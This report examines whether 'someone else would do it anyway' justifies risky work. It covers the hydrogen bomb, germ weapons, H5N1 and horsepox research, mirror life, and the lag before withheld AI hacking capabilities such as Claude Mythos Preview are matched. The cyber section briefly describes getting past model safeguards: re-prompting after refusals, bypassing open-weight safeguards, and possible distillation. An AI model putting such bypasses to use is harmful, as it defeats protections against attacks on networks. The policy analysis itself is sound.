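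Sakharov later wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his colleagues would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and carried on either way. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that he also rejected Fermi and Rabi's idea of an agreement. He was a junior physicist in 1949 and took no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is informed opinion and not proof. But he had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviet leadership by the time he wrote the memoirs, and no known document suggests that Stalin hesitated. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes him as saying that his position at the time had been almost "a mirror image" of Teller's.

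So another actor would have done it, but it is less clear that they would have done it as soon. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, tried to work out the timing in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He assumed that the United States held back, that the Soviet Union ignored its example, and that the Americans began a crash programme only after the first Soviet test involving fusion, in August 1953. He then compared when each country would probably have tested a "superbomb", meaning a bomb that uses a small fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion of any size.

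| Scenario | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the most probable alternative, Soviet scientists would have taken longer because no American test would have shown them that a much better design existed. York also thought they might have learned something from the fallout of the actual American test. Even in the worst case, the United States would have been at most a few months behind, and it had far more atomic bombs. An atomic bomb it tested in 1952 was slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

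Records that became available later cast doubt on York's most probable alternative. American experts had long dismissed the 1953 Soviet bomb, which had alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, as a dead end. Wellerstein and Geist found that its designers considered it a useful weapon and that it probably helped them develop their superbomb. By August 1955 they had a larger version ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, more than 80 times that of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. It used about four times as much nuclear material as their superbomb, so it would have been expensive to mass-produce. But the Soviet Union could have had a bomb of that size by 1955 even if its scientists had never found the better design. York's worst case was therefore more likely than he thought, though no worse for the United States.

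### The option nobody gave Truman

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the decision in The New York Review of Books in May 1982. He accepted that York was right about the technical risk but thought him wrong about the politics, because a president who held back alone would have suffered terribly if the Soviet Union had then seemed to pull ahead. Bundy concluded that Truman chose correctly, given the choice he was offered.

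Bundy complained that Truman could instead have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which was essentially a more detailed version of Fermi and Rabi's proposal. Without a test, no country could be sure that its design worked, and American instruments had just detected the first Soviet atomic explosion from a distance. The ban would therefore not have needed inspectors on Soviet territory, whom Stalin would never have accepted. Both countries could have continued theoretical work.

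York's dates make this idea stronger than it looks in Bundy's essay. If the Soviet Union had refused or cheated, the United States would have found out from the first Soviet test and could have caught up within a few years, without being in serious danger. The United States could therefore have made the offer without trusting Stalin. Sakharov's evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused or cheated, but a refusal would have done little more than delay the American program.

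A ban would have been harder to write than Bundy implied. The Advisory Committee itself strongly supported "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient, and the Americans tested one in 1951. About a fifth of the 1953 Soviet bomb's energy came from fusion, and American and Soviet experts disagreed for decades about whether it counted as a hydrogen bomb. They would probably also have disagreed about whether testing it broke a treaty.

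Bundy thought it more important to explain why nobody had tried to negotiate a ban than to judge whether one would have worked, and he didn't claim that Stalin would have agreed or that a ban would have lasted. Secrecy limited the debate to a handful of people, and even George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, didn't know how many atomic bombs his country had. The staff who prepared the decision never studied Fermi and Rabi's proposal. Oppenheimer and his opponents distrusted each other so much that neither side looked for a compromise. Truman wanted to decide before the newspapers took up the subject.

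### Checking the belief, and checking it again

American officials credited Germany with a lead it never had, and later underestimated the Soviet Union. Houghton recounts that they came to believe the Soviet Union was unlikely to have an atomic bomb before 1953, a date almost four years too late. York recalls that most American atomic scientists had correctly predicted in 1945 that it would take the Soviet Union four or five years, but that many officials had forgotten this estimate or never heard it. A developer can't correct for such errors by always assuming that its rivals are close, since that assumption would have been wrong about Germany.

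Checking was sometimes easy. Joliot could have cabled Fermi to ask whether Columbia would keep its papers back. In other cases people did check, but nobody had decided beforehand what they would do differently depending on the answer. The Allies sent Goudsmit's team into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got, and when the team reported that there was no German bomb, the work at Los Alamos continued as before. If Roosevelt had ordered a review of the project's purpose once the German threat had gone, Rotblat's colleagues would have had to argue for a bomb to use against Japan, though they might well have succeeded.

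Truman's question was also too narrow. Besides asking whether the Russians could build the weapon, he needed to ask how soon they would build it if the United States waited, whether an American programme would help them, and how much notice he would have.

Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the Second World War, tried to reopen the decision in early 1952. He argued that the first hydrogen bomb test would remove the last chance to stop these weapons, and took his case as far as Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. Acheson thought the programme already had too much technical success and political support to change, and Bundy judged that he was almost certainly right. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test on Bush's grounds, and it went ahead that November.

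## Biological research published or renounced despite rivals

In 1950 President Truman treated the Soviet Union's ability to build a hydrogen bomb as sufficient reason for the United States to build one. Almost twenty years later, President Richard Nixon rejected the same argument about biological weapons. The Pentagon had insisted that the United States needed them to match the Soviet Union, according to Time's *Banning the Germs*. On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the country would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defensive work such as immunisation.

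### Giving up germ weapons

Nixon gave up a biological weapons programme that worked. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* describes an arsenal of microbes for killing or disabling people and fungi for destroying wheat and rice, along with a laboratory, a test site and a factory. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort".

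A six-month review by the National Security Council had found that these weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Nobody could be sure where a disease would spread, and American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied for the change, also argued that germ weapons were cheap, so a rich nuclear power had more to lose than to gain if other countries copied them. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Nixon also meant the announcement to help persuade the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

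In 1972 governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. In August that year, Nixon told the Senate it would "enhance the security of the United States", as Byron (2012) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention took effect in 1975 but had no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued.

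The generals were right about their rival, but Nixon still seems to have made the better decision. An American arsenal would have added to the Soviet one without displacing any of it. Each programme would have carried its own risk of leaks and theft, and the American one would have led smaller countries to think such weapons were worth having. American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. The American review suggested that the United States was better off without these weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, which is nearly the reverse of a prisoner's dilemma. A country without nuclear weapons might have reached a different conclusion.

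American restraint did little to reassure Moscow. Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only when he toured the former American sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, argued that American intelligence had made this worse by feeding the Soviet Union false reports of a secret American programme. If he was right, the United States accepted the disadvantages of restraint while encouraging its rival to think the race was still on. Better information might not have stopped the Soviet programme, but the case is poor evidence of how a rival responds to restraint it can see.

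### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1, a strain of bird flu, was about whether to publish finished research. The virus rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but it had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The work was both gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities, and dual-use research, because the results could help both health officials and attackers.

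The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, what the journals should print. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised them to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained their reasoning in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Before the experiments, nobody had been sure that H5N1 could spread between mammals. Governments needed to know that it could, but the board thought sharing the method widely would be irresponsible.

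In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. As NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains, the majority no longer thought the papers described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data also suggested that knowledge of the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and the majority worried that withholding this knowledge would damage international cooperation on flu.

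The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus did appear to combine both properties and that his paper could therefore directly help someone planning an attack. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The board made a version of the claim that others will do it, writing that both teams had used well-known techniques and that "these and other laboratories around the world" would probably consider more experiments of this type. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, which supports the prediction. But the board used it to argue for guidelines on which experiments scientists should do, not for printing Fouchier's details. The majority would have needed evidence about particular rivals to argue that someone else would soon publish those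 details anyway, and it offered none. A team in Harbin, China, published related work in May 2013, so other laboratories were capable of it, but by then the team could read both papers.

Both sides also had to consider that the virus might acquire this ability naturally, as the board had said from the start. The majority's case for publication depended heavily on preparing for that. H5N1 has since spread between mammals in the wild and on farms, including American dairy cattle from 2024, so they were right to take the possibility seriously.

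However, a natural pandemic would not prevent a deliberate one, so a high natural risk supports publication only if the published details help people reduce that risk. Suppose nature has a 1 percent chance each year of starting an H5N1 pandemic, and publishing the methods adds a 0.1 percent chance that someone starts one deliberately. If the details let health officials prevent one natural pandemic in five, the total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, but if they prevent only one in twenty, it rises to 1.05 percent. The majority and the minority disagreed about numbers like these, which neither could measure.

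They had few options besides publishing everything or leaving the details out. Both sides wanted a secure way to give sensitive results only to people with a legitimate need for them, rather like a staged release of an AI model. The government had started work on such a system in December, but in March the board still described it as a pressing need with many unsolved legal problems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both teams, accepted the board's new advice in April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. Both papers were nevertheless in print by the end of June.

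### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

On 20 January 2012, both teams and other H5N1 scientists voluntarily agreed to suspend experiments that made the virus spread more easily between mammals, at first for 60 days. American government agencies that did or funded such work joined them. The pause lasted about a year, and no laboratory is known to have broken it. Members of this small field knew one another and published in the same journals, so anyone who ignored the pause would have found it hard to get credit for the results. The pause also only required them to delay the research.

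In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and H5N1, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, without waiting for other countries to do the same. It replaced the pause with a review of individual projects in December 2017. If foreign laboratories took up some of the work in the meantime, they offset part of the reduction in risk.

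Current policy is much broader. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for gain-of-function research in May 2025, and that the White House implied such research might have caused the covid pandemic. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, or recreating an extinct one. An independent panel must review borderline projects before they can receive funding. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that borderline work NIH paused in June 2025 stays suspended until agencies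 have guidance and reviews in place.

Under the policy, dangerous research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", and none of the prohibitions depends on what other countries do. The restraint is therefore unilateral, although the government also urges everyone else to stop. The government refuses to fund research in countries of concern, to keep American money from moving the work abroad. But the ban doesn't cover privately funded work, which a group of officials is to consider later, or foreign work that someone else funds.

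Microbiologists' main objection concerns natural outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to spend more on safe facilities and training instead. The objection is reasonable if the banned studies would have led to vaccines or earlier warnings, but the dissenters of 2012 doubted that such benefits would come soon.

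### Horsepox and the value of a demonstration

In January 2018 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues published a paper in PLOS ONE on how they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is probably extinct in nature and isn't a serious danger to people. But it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep samples of the smallpox virus, but guarding them would no longer be enough to prevent an outbreak if someone could make the virus from scratch.

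Evans argued that the possibility was already plain. Scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005. In 2015, experts advising the World Health Organization (WHO) had concluded that, because of such advances, nobody could ever rule out the return of smallpox. Evans thought the world had to accept this and work out how to respond. The company that funded him also hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine.

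Critics replied that expecting something to be possible is different from seeing it done. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz argued that smallpox had not returned partly because the virus was so hard to obtain, and that the techniques Evans had demonstrated could remove this barrier. A group that suspects a project will fail may never fund it. It has less reason to doubt once it knows that a small team has succeeded with a close relative of the virus, and it can avoid some expensive mistakes if it can also read the method.

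News reports in 2017 revealed that Evans had made the virus, which showed that it could be done. The paper explaining how to do it came out months later. His argument that everyone could see it coming is a fair defence of the announcement but a much weaker defence of the paper, because an expert who is sure that a virus can be made may still not know how to make it.

The NSABB had relied on the same distinction in 2011, when it advised journals to publish the bird flu result without the method. But just knowing that something is possible can have large effects, as it did after Joliot-Curie's second fission paper in 1939. A developer that announces a new AI capability also tells its rivals that the capability is achievable. If it publishes the weights, its rivals can use the model without knowing how to build it.

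Evans's defence has another weakness. His demonstration was not much of a warning if the possibility was obvious to everyone, and if governments needed a demonstration to take the danger seriously, some would-be attackers may have needed one too. He could reply that governments are slower than attackers to follow the science, and they may be, but he could have warned officials privately. In fact he had told a WHO committee about the work in 2016, more than a year before the paper appeared.

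Evans was also not known to be racing another team. "Someone would have done it eventually" is plausible, since DNA synthesis keeps getting cheaper. But how much the paper mattered depends on how long that would have taken, and on what governments would have done in the meantime to screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile vaccines. Current American policy would probably not have stopped him. It bans federal funding for recreating extinct organisms, but he worked in Canada with private money.

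### Stopping before anyone can start

Scientists have tried to stop work toward mirror life before the first demonstration. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. DNA is right-handed, for example, and proteins are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

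In December 2024 a group of 38 researchers warned that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the ability to create them was probably at least a decade away. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* recounts that some of the group had received a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, both members of the group, had hoped to help create mirror life before they came to argue that nobody should create it.

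They could hardly have said that someone else was about to do it. When the leading researchers in a tiny field stop, few people can replace them, and those few can no longer build on new results from the leaders.

Support for restraint then spread quickly. After a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 lists creating mirror organisms among the dangerous research that the government won't fund.

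Most of this is still advice. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told the magazine he was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium.

It isn't clear that everyone has stopped. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports that no research group is known to be working on mirror organisms and that experts think they are 10 to 30 years away. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists "have begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria". The two may be counting different things. Many biologists make mirror molecules, some of which could become longer-lasting drugs, and others are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Both kinds of work can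 make a mirror bacterium easier to build even if nobody involved wants one, so the time remaining can shrink without anyone breaking their word.

Scientists therefore have to decide where to stop. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, points out that mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and have little use. This makes restraint easier than in flu research, where the same result can be both useful and dangerous. The hard cases fall between the two, and the main one is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs much easier to manufacture. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept one that was never put into a cell. Oehm wants the limit set well short of a mirror bacterium, because if it were set just short of one, even a slight overstep would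 put the world at risk.

The biochemist David Perrin doubts that there is a disaster to prevent. He notes that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. He expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater danger. Researchers can test some of his claims on mirror molecules without making anything alive. If he is right, a moratorium would delay some useful research and prevent little harm.

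*Mirror Life*, an article by scientists in Think Global Health, warns that once the technology is feasible, nobody may be able to stop a determined attacker from using it. AI developers often make a similar prediction and conclude that they may as well go ahead. *Mirror Life* argues instead that governments should turn voluntary restraint into law while nobody can yet build the organism. Delaying a capability is worth more if it can't be contained once it exists.

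### When restraint was matched

| Case | Who else could have done it | How soon | Did others hold back too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons, 1969 | Several governments | The Soviet Union already had a programme | Most countries joined the treaty, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | A few specialised laboratories | Two teams finished at about the same time | Yes, for about a year |
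| Horsepox, 2018 | An unknown number of virology laboratories | Unknown, with no known rival | Evans did not hold back |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Perhaps 10 to 30 years | Apparently, though most have given up little |

Having few rivals did not guarantee that restraint would be matched. The United States had one main rival in germ weapons, the Soviet Union, which cheated for two decades. The flu researchers had several rivals, but they all held back, because they could see most of what the others were doing and didn't have to give up much. Restraint on mirror life has had the same advantages so far, but it may lose them if mirror ribosomes become profitable, since companies would then have a reason to build them and keep their progress secret.

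## How long a withheld AI capability stays out of other hands

Nobody knows how long another laboratory would have taken to make horsepox. The evidence on AI is better, because testers can compare a model that its developer withheld with the models that later caught up. They use this comparison to measure the substitution lag, the time between one developer gaining a capability and another actor obtaining an adequate equivalent. If attackers could get something as good as Alder's hospital model within three weeks, withholding it would achieve very little.

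The lag also depends on who the other actor is. A rival company may match a model long before its customers can use its version, and they may use it through a monitored service long before anyone can download the weights.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but began a staged release with a version less than a tenth of that size because it worried about misuse such as disinformation. It released the full weights in November, 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026).

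Other groups learned to build the model much sooner than that. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Yet nobody had published a model as large as the full GPT-2. The AI company Hugging Face and the researchers behind a similar model called Grover both decided against doing so, and OpenAI noted that both had explicitly adopted staged release. AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator, noting that it was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

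Six months after the announcement, several others had built such a system, but no one else had published one. OpenAI's example seems to have helped discourage them from publishing.

That changed between August and November, when two researchers at Brown University published the weights of their full-size replica. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. Cohen also told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's own tests partly support his claim, because programs that detect machine-written text became more accurate after training on the output of larger models.

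When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that larger language models had come out since August and that motivated actors could replicate such models without its help. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version released in August. These findings made the release easier to defend, but they make it hard to tell whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm.

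GPT-3 took longer to copy. OpenAI described the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020 and later sold hosted access to it. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, found that DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came out after 23 months.

Several companies built models of similar size in between. Huawei's PanGu-α had 200 billion parameters, the South Korean company Naver's HyperCLOVA 204 billion and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 178 billion, according to Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*. SCSP's *LLMs Tracker* (2023) dates them to April, May and August 2021. Size alone doesn't make a model an adequate substitute, since PanGu-α, which was trained on Chinese text, was of little use to someone who wanted to produce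 English.

For people outside these companies, the lag was even longer. Meta let only researchers it approved download OPT-175B. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3's publication, Rethink Priorities was 90 percent confident that nobody could simply download a model that was clearly better.

Computing power was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent only about $6 million on OPT-175B two years later, partly because it had more efficient chips. Running a finished model was far cheaper. Someone with a copy of BLOOM, a similar model whose weights were public, could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of computing.

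These lags can look longer than they are when a developer delays publishing its results. Rethink Priorities estimated that DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher by nine months, so an outsider in early 2021 would have thought OpenAI was still ahead of everyone.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its rivals

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The software developer Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

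The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 computers and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

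Just over three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI found that it finished the simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. On shorter expert-level tasks, it scored 71.4 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

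But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's partners were using a stronger one. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version also finished a second simulation that no model had completed before.

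The research group Epoch AI then combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it estimated that the version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners had was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend. Many of the tests on which the two models had first looked equal were too easy to separate them. The true gap was therefore probably several months of ordinary progress, but the interval is wide enough that it could have been much shorter.

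The gap also depended on what people wanted the model to do. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploit development, or writing code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI found less evidence that it was much better at finding flaws. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, and raised four false alarms. People who only wanted to find flaws may therefore have had adequate substitutes before April, but those who wanted working exploits had to wait.

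By July, four publicly available closed models had finished "The Last Ones", the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Some may have been Anthropic's own. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5, a public relative of Mythos Preview, nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, which would fit if he was counting from when the model was ready.

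A rival can also produce a dangerous model without trying to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming. If so, Birch may match Alder's dangerous capability just by making its own model better at ordinary office work.

However, an equally capable hosted model may be less useful to an attacker who subscribes to it. American companies put safeguards on their public models, and AISI usually tests those models with the safeguards switched off. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a less capable model, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as past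 those of another released six months earlier.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. They included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in free use of the model (Carvão, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, 2026). Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

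Public records show a similar surge. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Some of the increase may have come from the money that Anthropic and others were spending on the search rather than from any special ability of Mythos Preview. The cause hardly matters to the hospitals and their patients, but if older models could have found the same flaws with the same budget, the repairs did not depend on withholding Mythos Preview.

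Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the best tools, a thousand times as many as it had given access. It chose partners whose software many others depend on, which partly compensates for the shortfall, but a safer web browser does not protect a hospital's neglected local software.

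Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The most worrying of these would be open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

### How far behind open models are

AISI published its first public estimate of that delay, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out how a program functions, at levels from novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and ten at "The Last Ones". For each result, AISI looked for the closed model that had performed about equally well and compared the release dates.

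| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that leading open models were four to seven months behind. In earlier internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The four-to-seven-month range is for the best open model on each test, so a typical open model would be further behind.

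The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got less far, so its low price doesn't make it the best value for an attacker. But on short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost 28 cents per task and Opus cost $12.50. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, AISI asked again.

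AISI gave several reasons for caution. It has only a few simulations like "The Last Ones", so it put more weight on the short tasks. When a model stalls halfway through a simulation, testers can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or can't follow a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results cover only hacking, so they don't show how far behind open models are in biology, for example.

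The estimate is also hard to use for prediction, because AISI measured how long open models had taken to reach a level that closed models had passed months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched the best models of February, but Mythos Preview appeared in April and was a much bigger advance than usual. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would make the same jump as quickly.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave an early indication. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models.

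| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

On the simulation "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6 had in April. Opus 4.6 was about five months older, so the lag was in the usual range. But Kimi K3 also finished the simulation once in ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. Less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people could download a model that sometimes did what had made Mythos Preview famous, but not one that did so reliably or could write the most dangerous exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers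 from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. Better ones might not have helped for long, because people who run an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted about GLM-5.2.

One success in ten attempts doesn't put Kimi K3 in the same class as Mythos Preview, so that result doesn't settle whether Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months was right. But a weaker model can be dangerous too. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it access. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI had already advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access to their systems and keep full logs.

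### Whom withholding delays

If withholding a model delays both attackers and defenders, the developer needs to know which group will wait longer. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* offers a simple way to think about this.

Suppose that a developer withholds a model and that an actor has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment. Let *λ* be the rate at which this happens per year, so that the actor waits 1/*λ* years on average. The probability that the actor still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−*λt*), where exp is the exponential function. If the developer had released the model at the start, the actor would certainly have had it. The release therefore adds an expected capability of

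*q*·exp(−*λt*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that actor. The quicker an actor can find a substitute, the less a release adds.

In Commey's first example, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years, and defenders at a rate of 1.5 a year, an average wait of eight months. The model is equally useful to both, so *q* is 1. Without a release, attackers would have an 18 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year, and defenders a 78 percent chance. After one year, release has therefore added exp(−0.2), or 0.819, to the attackers' expected capability and exp(−1.5), or 0.223, to the defenders', so it has helped the attackers 3.7 times as much.

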